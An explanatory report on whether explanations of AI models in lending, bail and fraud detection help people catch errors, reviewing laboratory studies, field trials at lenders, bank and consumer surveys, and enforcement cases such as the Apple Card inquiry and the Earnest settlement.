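Explanations can persuade people to accept an AI's answer even when it is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of written reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations improved the students' accuracy when the algorithm was right and reduced it when the algorithm was wrong. *AI explanations may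 do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, which suggests that AI systems that explain their recommendations may lead to worse decisions than systems that don't. Experience in the task may therefore not be enough to protect people from being misled by explanations.

Unfaithful explanations can also have this effect. In "How do I fool you?" (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote misleading explanations of a model for bail decisions and showed them to people with legal knowledge. Explanations that concealed the model's use of race and gender made people more willing to trust it.

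*The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) provides the best evidence from a lending task that people can learn to resist bad advice. Participants without lending expertise invested in loans on a simulated peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to one another, with help from an AI that explained its predictions. Some also received guidance based on expert knowledge about how to interpret the facts in a loan application. Those who received this guidance trusted the AI less and relied on it less when it was wrong.

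However, overall investment performance did not measurably improve. Reducing over-reliance is still valuable, particularly if the mistakes people catch are the most costly ones. Both groups used the same kind of AI assistant, so the reduction in over-reliance came from the added knowledge. The experiment suggests that explanations are safer when people have something to compare them with.

The same condition may explain much of the disagreement among the other studies. In Chan's second experiment, people had a private fact about the applicant, and explanations helped those who combined them with that fact. In the mazes, people could see the walls. The TU Delft participants had neither private facts nor knowledge of lending, and their over-reliance rose with all four kinds of explanation. Nobody has tested this condition's role directly, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to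 establish it.

For lending, the evidence that explanations increase over-reliance is currently stronger than the evidence that they reduce it. He and colleagues recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, separated right advice from wrong, and found a large effect with every interface. The evidence for a reduction is more limited. The result for counterfactuals is exploratory, the investment game study measured overrides without showing that they were correct, and Dikmen and Burns tested additional knowledge, not the explanations themselves. Explanations don't necessarily mislead people, but a bank can't assume that they protect against over-reliance and has to create the conditions in which they do.

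It would be sensible to test giving staff the borrower's documents, training them to connect what they know with the stated reasons, and allowing them time to check. Working loan officers have some advantages over these participants. They may have spoken to the applicant, seen how similar loans turned out, and learned which explanations to doubt. But they must also meet targets and answer to managers, and some earn more when their loans perform well, which is the incentive that made Chan's participants less willing to look at explanations.

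## Field trials inside lenders and banks

Most of the laboratory participants who followed bad loan advice had never assessed a real borrower. Several research teams have run similar tests with people who assess borrowers or payments for a living. Explanations clearly improved decisions in some of these trials and made no measurable difference in others.

### Loan evaluators at a microlender

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. They varied how much the company's evaluators knew about each applicant, whether the evaluators worked with a machine-learning model, and whether they saw an explanation of its decisions.

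W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an article from the American business school where Lu teaches, describes the two sets of facts. The smaller set had 12 that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The larger set added about 60 that loan officers rarely see, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, spending on online gaming cards, and how often the applicant visited shopping centres, cinemas or hospitals. The default rates were:

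| Who decided | 12 facts | About 70 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators alone | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Model alone | – | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model's explanations | about 10.3% | 3.1% |

The 12.8% was the company's default rate before it introduced the model. Most of the improvement came from the model, which achieved 5.2% with the larger set of facts and no human help. Evaluators who also saw its explanations lowered the rate by another 2.1 percentage points, eliminating about 40% of the remaining defaults.

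Those 2.1 points are the evidence for explanations, because Lu and Zhang found that evaluators who had only the extra facts or only the explanations did not improve on the model's results. The researchers think that having both made evaluators reconsider each case. Once evaluators knew which facts the model had used, they connected them with facts it had not used, and some of these connections corrected its mistakes. For example, an evaluator who learns that the model marked an applicant down for frequent hospital visits might check the applicant's other movements and conclude that she works at the hospital.

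Unlike most laboratory participants, these evaluators could compare the explanations with the rest of the applicant's file. The model had the same file, so the evaluators contributed by interpreting the facts differently.

The explanations also affected how the company treated men and women. The model used online gaming as a key sign of creditworthiness, and men play more than women, so its decisions were biased by gender. The gap between men and women shrank when evaluators saw the explanations. Lu attributes this to rethinking by the evaluators.

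Alternatively, two biases may have partly cancelled out. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, found that human evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly from preference and partly from beliefs about who repays. The published version, *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (2026), adds that models trained on such decisions inherit a weaker form of the bias. If the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's trial also favoured women, giving them more influence would have narrowed a gap that favoured men, whether or not they thought harder. At a bank whose staff favour men, the same explanations might not narrow the gap.

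A default rate also leaves out the people a lender turns away. Suppose a lender approves 500 applicants and 50 default, a rate of 10%. If it had refused 100 of them, including 40 of the defaulters, its rate would have been 2.5%, but it would have turned away 60 borrowers who would have repaid. Researchers also have to count these wrongful refusals to judge whether decisions improved.

### Better-aimed overrides

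*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examines both kinds of mistake and when evaluators should overrule an algorithm. Evaluators assessed loan applications with limited or rich information, and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though the gain varied across the four combinations.

The algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it. Seeing the rationale did make their overrides more selective and more likely to improve the decision.

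An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an algorithm is right about 950 of 1,000 applications. Without seeing its rationale, evaluators overrule it 40 times and are right 15 times, so they correct 15 mistakes and make 25 new ones, leaving 940 correct decisions. With the rationale, they overrule it 42 times and are right 30 times, leaving 968 correct decisions. They overrule the algorithm about as often in both cases, but their changes improve the results only when they see the rationale.

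When there are only two options, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. This is hard to achieve when the algorithm is good. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, random overrides will be right only 5% of the time.

The evaluators did better than that by noticing what the researchers call "self-contradiction", where the factors the algorithm highlights seem inconsistent with one another. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant and highlight a steady income, a small loan relative to that income, and frequent moves between cities. The first two would normally count in the applicant's favour, so the evaluator has a reason to review the recommendation.

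A loan officer who can't tell whether a plausible reason is wrong about a particular borrower may still notice when the stated reasons contradict each other. However, she will miss mistakes whose stated reasons are consistent. A contradiction may also come from the explanation method instead of the algorithm, since LIME and SHAP often disagree about the same prediction. And if a lender has a language model turn the factors into fluent prose, the prose may hide a contradiction from her.

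Wang and colleagues found that disagreement between evaluators and the algorithm had a nonlinear effect, and Lu explained that too much of it made decisions worse. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed more from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often, but this did not add value. A bank therefore can't get good oversight just by choosing reviewers whose approach differs from its model's.

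According to ASU News, the overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted. Lu attributes this to corrections in particular cases rather than looser standards overall, and considers it fairer because a wrongful refusal harms someone who would have repaid. He recommends that banks set rules for when staff may overrule a model and regularly check how overrides affect both kinds of mistake.

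These two papers are the best field evidence that explanations can improve lending decisions. But they share two authors and have very similar designs, so they provide less support than two unrelated trials would.

### Fraud analysts and the missing benefit

Tests with fraud analysts were less encouraging. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to judge real online purchases. Many of the researchers worked for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The analysts first judged purchases from their details alone, then judged others with a model's fraud score added, and others with both the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which calculates how each step in a decision tree changes the prediction.

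The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the purchase details. Adding the score made them faster and much less accurate. Explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. A bank that compared only the score with and without explanations would conclude that explanations work, and would miss the larger loss of accuracy caused by adding the score.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test under more realistic conditions, with the same online retailer and analysts, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). The retailer's model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves purchases below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Analysts mostly review purchases with scores in between, but also some that the retailer flags for other reasons.

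One change was the share of fraud. Half of the purchases in the earlier test were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts normally review. This can reverse a result. Suppose an explanation leads analysts to reject an extra 20% of fraudulent purchases and an extra 10% of legitimate ones. For every 100 purchases, the effects would be:

| | Half are fraudulent | 15% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
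| Extra frauds stopped | 10 | 3 |
| Extra legitimate purchases blocked | 5 | 8.5 |
| Change in correct decisions | +5 | −5.5 |

Instead of accuracy, the researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. An analyst who blocks five legitimate $20 purchases makes more mistakes than one who lets through a single $2,000 fraud, but costs the retailer much less. The measure allowed for customers who pay another way after a refusal, customers who never come back, and the further fraud that lax checks attract. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

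None of the explanation methods reduced these losses compared with showing the score alone, and the methods did not differ statistically from one another. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which summarises the result, notes that each purchase came with 112 facts. The analysts therefore had plenty of information to compare the explanations with.

The test could have missed a small benefit. Each condition had 500 purchases, only about 75 of which would have been fraudulent, and a few expensive frauds can dominate a measure based on money. But the results make a large benefit unlikely, at least for these analysts and this retailer.

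Amarasinghe and colleagues also included random and irrelevant explanations as controls. If a real explanation had helped, these controls would have shown whether its content mattered or whether any chart would have had the same effect. Researchers and banks often omit even the simpler comparison with a score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of SHAP in surgery for this omission. The study compared anaesthetists who had a model and its explanations with anaesthetists who had neither, so it could not show whether the explanations added anything to the model.

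### Differences from the laboratory

Expertise may help loan evaluators use explanations better than laboratory participants do, but it can't be enough by itself, because the fraud analysts were also experts.

Experts may also make a different kind of mistake. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) gave 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors simplified versions of real applications and paid them a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI advice, some saw the AI's score as a probability, and others learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold.

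With the threshold at 50%, the specialists were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 4 points more accurate than those who saw the full probability. Seeing the full probability therefore improved accuracy by only about 2 points, and left specialists about 10 points below the best they could have done. They had no useful information that the AI lacked, so departing from its advice could only make them less accurate on average. Less experienced specialists gained more from the AI, apparently because they were more willing to follow it.

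Laboratory participants often accepted too much bad advice, whereas these specialists ignored too much good advice. An explanation that only made people more compliant would harm the laboratory participants and help the specialists, even if neither group learned to recognise a mistake. The better-targeted overrides in Wang and colleagues' trial therefore matter more than the fall in defaults, because they suggest that evaluators became better at telling good recommendations from bad.

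Laboratory studies also often include many algorithmic mistakes on purpose, whereas the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' trial was rarely wrong. Evaluators could therefore have relied on it far too much and still made good decisions overall, although someone would have borne the consequences of each mistake they accepted.

Working evaluators also have more at stake than laboratory participants and get more feedback. But the avoidance Chan observed suggests higher stakes could hurt as well as help. None of these trials varied stakes or feedback separately, so it is uncertain how much either matters.

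The kind of explanation may matter most. The evaluators in Wang and colleagues' trial saw a few key factors and could check whether they were consistent. That check may work poorly for fraud analysts, who mainly see purchases with middling scores. An explanation of a middling score often contains reasons on both sides, even when the score is sensible, so a contradiction is only weak evidence that the score is wrong. This would explain the difference between the trials, but nobody has tested it.

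### A banker's approval of AI advice

A company can also make a model's advice more acceptable by having a person approve it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Customers saw no explanation of the model, but the trial separates how persuasive advice is from how accurate it is.

The bank was considering whether to offer its customers personal loans as an investment. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans held back for testing. Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each, once alone and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation.

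The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. Overall, their recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures imply that the bankers were right about 45% of the time when they disagreed with the AI. They had experience and a reason to try, but they saw only the facts the AI had used and an unexplained rating. Lu and Zhang would not have expected them to add much under these conditions.

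The researchers then recruited customers visiting two of the bank's branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and a lottery determined who would be paid according to one of their decisions. They decided alone, saw advice and decided again. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second, but was told only that it came from a banker.

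| | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Customers followed the advice, on four loans where it was identical | 68% | 79% |

Across all ten loans, customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, after the researchers allowed for differences in the advice and the customers. The increase was 21 points for riskier loans. For safer loans it was 9 points and not statistically significant.

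Customers followed the joint advice no more than the advice attributed to a banker alone, so they probably weren't persuaded by the idea that a banker and an AI would correct each other's mistakes.

Customers were also told how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 100 people in which the advice was identical and everyone was told that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the advice more when a banker was involved, but the researchers found no evidence that participants thought it was more accurate. The effect came mainly from emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, especially when they were unsure about an investment.

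The bank's customers benefited from this. The researchers estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher with a banker involved, with nearly all of the gain coming from riskier loans. Customers gained because most of the advice was right. If people follow both good and bad advice 15.5 percentage points more often, their share of correct decisions rises by about 6 points when 70% of the advice is right, but falls by about 3 points when only 40% is. Yang and colleagues warn that customers could lose out in this way where AI predictions are unreliable.

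Lenders should be careful when they tell refused applicants that a member of staff reviewed the decision. Applicants may then be less likely to challenge it, even if the reviewer was no better than the model at spotting mistakes. This could undermine the right to human intervention in European law, which exists partly so that people can contest decisions.

### What human discretion adds and costs

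Other studies examine what staff contribute, but do not test explanations. They help show how much a good explanation could achieve.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in car lending that compared human underwriters with an algorithm. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider around the cutoffs where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. An explanation can't remove that conflict, because an underwriter who gains from making a loan may already understand the risk.

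*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a trial with 428 companies that supplied goods on credit and used the same service to score their business customers. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider for adjusting the machine's recommended credit lines. Companies with the slider departed more from the recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more.

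Credit risk improved only among very opaque private firms, which had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no measurable difference. Where suppliers competed for a customer, the slider led them to take on worse credit risks, although they also won more orders. They may have accepted the risk deliberately, but their decisions would look like mistakes if judged by repayment alone.

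*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually detailed records from a Chinese small-business lender. The lender's AI draws on more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The researchers compared the profit on each loan approved in 2024 with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms.

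Officers added value on average, but the results varied widely. They did better when they used information that the AI could not easily collect, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why there had been a lawsuit. Using such information was worth roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent, depending on the kind.

Conflicts of interest had a larger effect, reducing the value officers added by roughly 0.6 to 1 percentage points. These conflicts included coming from the borrower's home town and lagging behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. Results were also worse at the busiest hours, around national holidays, and when officers asked for figures that the AI had already processed. The researchers treat such requests as a sign that the officers distrusted the AI.

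In July 2024 the lender began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. This change led officers to make better use of what they learned in interviews and reduced the damage from conflicts of interest. But distrust of the AI and tiredness did more damage than before, apparently because of the same change.

Explanations might be most useful in those interviews. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers used striking figures in an application as "red flags" that showed them where to gather more information. An explanation could likewise show an officer what to ask about. She would then use it to gather information the model lacks, instead of trying to judge the recommendation from the explanation itself.

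### Refused applicants, single firms and other laws

Gaps in lenders' records on refused applicants affect these studies too. Chen and colleagues analysed only approved loans, so if an officer refused a good borrower whom the AI would have accepted, the lost profit is missing from their results. Officers may therefore have added less value than the figures suggest. Counting wrongful refusals requires observing or estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid.

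Each trial also depends on one lender, bank, retailer or scoring service. Both fraud experiments used the same three analysts, so one unusual analyst could have changed the results. Companies that let researchers experiment on their decisions may be better run than those that refuse.

Several of the trials were too short to show lasting effects. Costello and colleagues say they can't judge how discretion affects loan portfolios in the long run. Staff might learn to spot a model's typical mistakes after a year of reading its explanations, or they might stop reading them.

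The Chinese lender's results may not carry over to countries without a cap on interest rates. It brought loan officers back partly because a new cap stopped its AI from charging risky borrowers more. The strongest result for explanations came from evaluators who could see applicants' gaming, drinking and hospital visits. An American lender that refused someone mainly because of her gaming habits would have to give that reason in her adverse action notice, and it might face a discrimination claim because men and women differ in how much they game. Many lenders would therefore avoid such data. In Lu and Zhang's trial, evaluators who had explanations but only the 12 conventional facts added nothing to the model's performance.

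## What banks, consumers and enforcement records report

Field trials cover only the few companies that let researchers experiment on their decisions. Surveys and enforcement records cover many more, but they contain only what people say about themselves or what an authority found.

### What UK firms say they understand

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation. The most common methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs for the model as a whole, and SHAP (64%).

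The survey also asked firms how well they understood the AI in their operations, whether they had built or bought it. Of those using AI or planning to within three years, 34% claimed "complete understanding" and 46% "partial understanding". About 72 firms used explanation methods and about 34 claimed complete understanding, so if every firm answered both questions, more than half of those using explanation methods did not claim to understand their AI fully.

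This doesn't prove that the methods failed. A bank might understand its credit model well and still answer "partial" because of a chatbot it bought, and the Bank of England attributes the shortfall largely to models from outside vendors. Firms also rated themselves, so one that has studied its models' weaknesses may give itself a lower rating than one that hasn't.

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that only 34% of management felt they had a full grasp of their models' complexities. But the survey behind that figure asked about each firm's understanding, so it can't show what share of managers feel that way.

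The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) followed in October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey. Outside vendors supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024, and 34% of respondents said limited transparency held back their use of outside systems. The two surveys drew on different sets of firms, so the trend is uncertain. If it is real, a larger share of highly material systems now comes from outside vendors, whose systems firms said they understood least.

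Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026. SHAP can divide a credit score among a fixed list of inputs, but it is much less suited to explaining why a language model wrote a particular paragraph. The 2024 figures on explanation methods may therefore apply to a shrinking share of the systems firms use.

### Bankers who would accept a black box

In the summer of 2026 FT Longitude, a research company in the Financial Times group, put questions to 300 senior bankers from 31 countries. The survey's sponsors were SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) gives these results:

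| Executives' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| AI already makes autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank | 10% |
| Expect this within two years | 25% |
| Expect this within five years | 76% |
| Would consider a less transparent model for better performance | 63% |
| Bank monitors in real time whether its models are drifting | 19% |
| Bank has no "kill switch" for a model that crosses set limits | 42% |

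The meaning of the 63% depends on how the question was worded. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes executives as willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. EconoTimes reports the weaker claim that they "would consider" it. Neither version specifies how much better the model would have to be or what it would be used for. Returns and liquidity matter most in investing and in managing a bank's own cash, where there are no rejected applicants to notify. The 63% therefore doesn't measure how many bankers would reject borrowers without being able to explain why.

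The headline of *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), a press release from the sponsor, SAS, continues "even if they can't explain them". This combines two separate answers. 76% expected autonomous decisions and 63% would accept a black box, so between 39% and 63% gave both answers. SAS also sells tools for managing model risk, so it benefits commercially from a finding that banks lack such controls. The numbers may still be right, but they are weak evidence of what banks will do by 2031.

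UK firms report much more modest plans. According to DIGIT, 2% of firms that completed the full survey had AI agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. The two surveys are compatible because the UK survey looks one year ahead and the other looks five, and because a credit model can make automatic decisions without being an agent.

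Many of the executives evidently don't regard an explanation as essential. They would rely on a model because it performs well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose much the same, but they also require continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs. If 63% of the executives would accept a black box and only 19% work at banks with real-time monitoring, then at least 44% would accept one even though their banks lack that monitoring. In lending, real-time monitoring can quickly detect that a bank's applicants have changed, but the bank still has to wait months to learn whether they repay.

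Some regulators also have doubts about relying on staff to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Their doubts are consistent with the experiments in which people given explanations accepted more bad advice. But even if a director is accountable, a firm won't catch wrong refusals unless someone tests for them.

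### What consumers say they want

The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts for the FCA in April 2026. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* asked what would make them more likely to use AI tools to manage their money, and let them choose up to three answers:

| What would make people more likely to use AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong | 32% |
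| A proven record of accuracy and reliability | 30% |
| Being able to opt out or speak to a person | 22% |
| Understanding how it makes decisions and uses their data | 21% |
| Recommendations that are clearly explained and easy to understand | 12% |
| None of the options | 24% |

More people chose protection or a proven record than chose either kind of explanation. The option about understanding also combined two subjects, so some of the 21% may have cared only about their data. But people who could choose only three options may have wanted explanations and wanted other things more. In a separate question, 55% were highly concerned that AI would make it harder to understand how decisions about their finances are made, but ten of the other eleven concerns on the list scored higher, led by misuse of personal data at 68%.

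Consumers also distinguished between clear explanations and correct ones. While 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly, only 16% trusted them to avoid giving misleading information. Among people who had used AI when shopping for financial products, between 62% and 80% compared its advice with other sources, depending on the product, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion. These behaviours are self-reported, so the figures measure reliance less reliably than records of people's choices would.

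Most of these questions were about tools such as ChatGPT, which consumers choose to use, whereas a refused borrower has not chosen the lender's model. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, surveyed the public and bank employees about that situation. They report a desire for a right to an explanation after an unsuccessful application, including the bank's criteria and the weight given to each, and argue that Parliament should create such a right.

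But wanting an explanation doesn't show that it would help. Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they want one, and they can't know whether it would be faithful. A letter giving the wrong reason could satisfy them as much as one giving the right reason. People may also misjudge what they can do with the information. In the FCA's experiment, the group most satisfied with its information was the worst at spotting wrong decisions. A lender could learn more by randomly assigning different explanations to refused applicants, then counting how many errors they correct and how many applicants later get credit.

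Lui and colleagues' argument doesn't depend entirely on such a test, because they also reason that applicants can't give fully informed consent to an opaque process and that an explanation afterwards helps to complete that consent. An applicant might be owed reasons even if the reasons never help her overturn a decision. That is a good argument for giving her the explanation, but it doesn't give the bank any more reason to believe that its model was right about her.

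### Apple Card: an accusation that an explanation could not settle

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only blame the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

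Customers didn't get an explanation they could use, and American law probably didn't require one. These customers had been approved, and someone who hasn't asked for a particular credit limit generally isn't entitled to a notice when the limit is low.

The investigators asked for reasons, but they also obtained the bank's lending policies and records, interviewed customers who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had received similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. But it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

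The bank could explain the complainants' limits by factors such as credit scores, debts and income. Some complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances must be offered the same terms, but lenders don't assess people that way. A prompt explanation might have cleared up this misunderstanding and prevented much of the anger at the bank, but it could not have answered the accusation. A woman who learns that her short credit history explains her low limit still doesn't know whether men with equally short histories got the same limit. The investigators could find that out only by comparing outcomes.

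Their comparison was also limited because it held credit characteristics equal. It tested whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but not whether those characteristics reflect older inequalities. For example, a woman may have a thin credit file because her family's accounts were all in her husband's name. Someone relying on an explanation of the model or on this kind of test would not count that against the bank.

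### Earnest: reasons that were allegedly wrong

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. No court ruled on the allegations.

According to the attorney general, Earnest's notices to refused applicants did not accurately state the reasons. If so, the first premise was false for these explanations, and the applicants had little chance of noticing. But most of the case was about the decisions themselves. One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants less likely to be approved and gave them worse terms. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair effects and had trained them on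 discretionary decisions by its own staff.

An accurate explanation would have helped much more with the immigration rule than with the college default rate. The immigration rule was explicit, so an applicant who received a truthful letter would have known exactly what to object to. If a letter correctly listed the college default rate as counting against her, the rate would look like an ordinary financial factor. Its effect on Black and Hispanic applicants shows up only when groups are compared.

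The allegation that the model was trained on underwriters' decisions also matters. Such a model predicts what those underwriters would decide, which may differ from who repays. Even a perfect SHAP explanation of it would show only which facts mattered to those underwriters in the past.

The settlement focused on how Earnest manages its models. It required written policies, fair-lending tests and reports to the attorney general, so Earnest could not have complied just by writing better letters.

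### The CFPB's examinations: unchecked reasons and unequal results

In January 2025, the CFPB published findings from its examinations of lenders' credit-scoring models in a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technology. Some of the models had more than 1,000 inputs. The CFPB did not name the lenders, so outsiders can't check the findings or tell how typical those lenders were.

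The examiners found that lenders had not done enough to ensure their adverse action notices gave the right reasons. The notices might have been accurate, but the lenders had not shown that they were. The examiners told lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick those reasons. In doing so, they applied the first premise of the argument for relying on explanations to credit models already in use.

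They also found that some credit card models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. To see whether this was avoidable, examiners used freely available software to search for alternative versions of the models, and found some that seemed to predict about as well with smaller gaps between groups. Blattner and colleagues had found something similar when they simulated a regulator who targets a particular harm.

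Checking the notices and comparing the results exposed problems that needed separate fixes. Validating every reason a lender gave would have made its letters trustworthy without changing the gap in approvals, and a lender that switched to a fairer model could still have sent an applicant the wrong reason if it hadn't validated its explanations.

### Failures that never reach a regulator

These cases can't show how often explanations fail. Authorities publish the problems they find and a few prominent inquiries that find none, but nobody knows how many other lenders have the same problems. The Apple Card inquiry began because a man with a large online following complained, and most people who get a disappointing credit limit don't have a large following.

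The most serious failures may be the hardest to detect. Applicants know something is wrong when they receive no reason or an absurd one, but a plausible false reason gives them no apparent cause to complain. Plausible false explanations are therefore probably missing from the record more often than obviously bad ones.

All three cases also concern possible discrimination, partly because authorities can detect it by comparing groups. It is harder for them to identify an individual who was wrongly refused a loan they would have repaid.

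Authorities also change what they look for. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. The examiners had relied on unequal results to identify the gaps in credit card models, so a fall in federal cases of this kind would not show that lenders' models had become fairer. In the UK, cases may increase. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action over AI failings that the FCA has detected at more than 200 financial companies. An increase would be better evidence of closer FCA scrutiny than of worsening AI at those companies.
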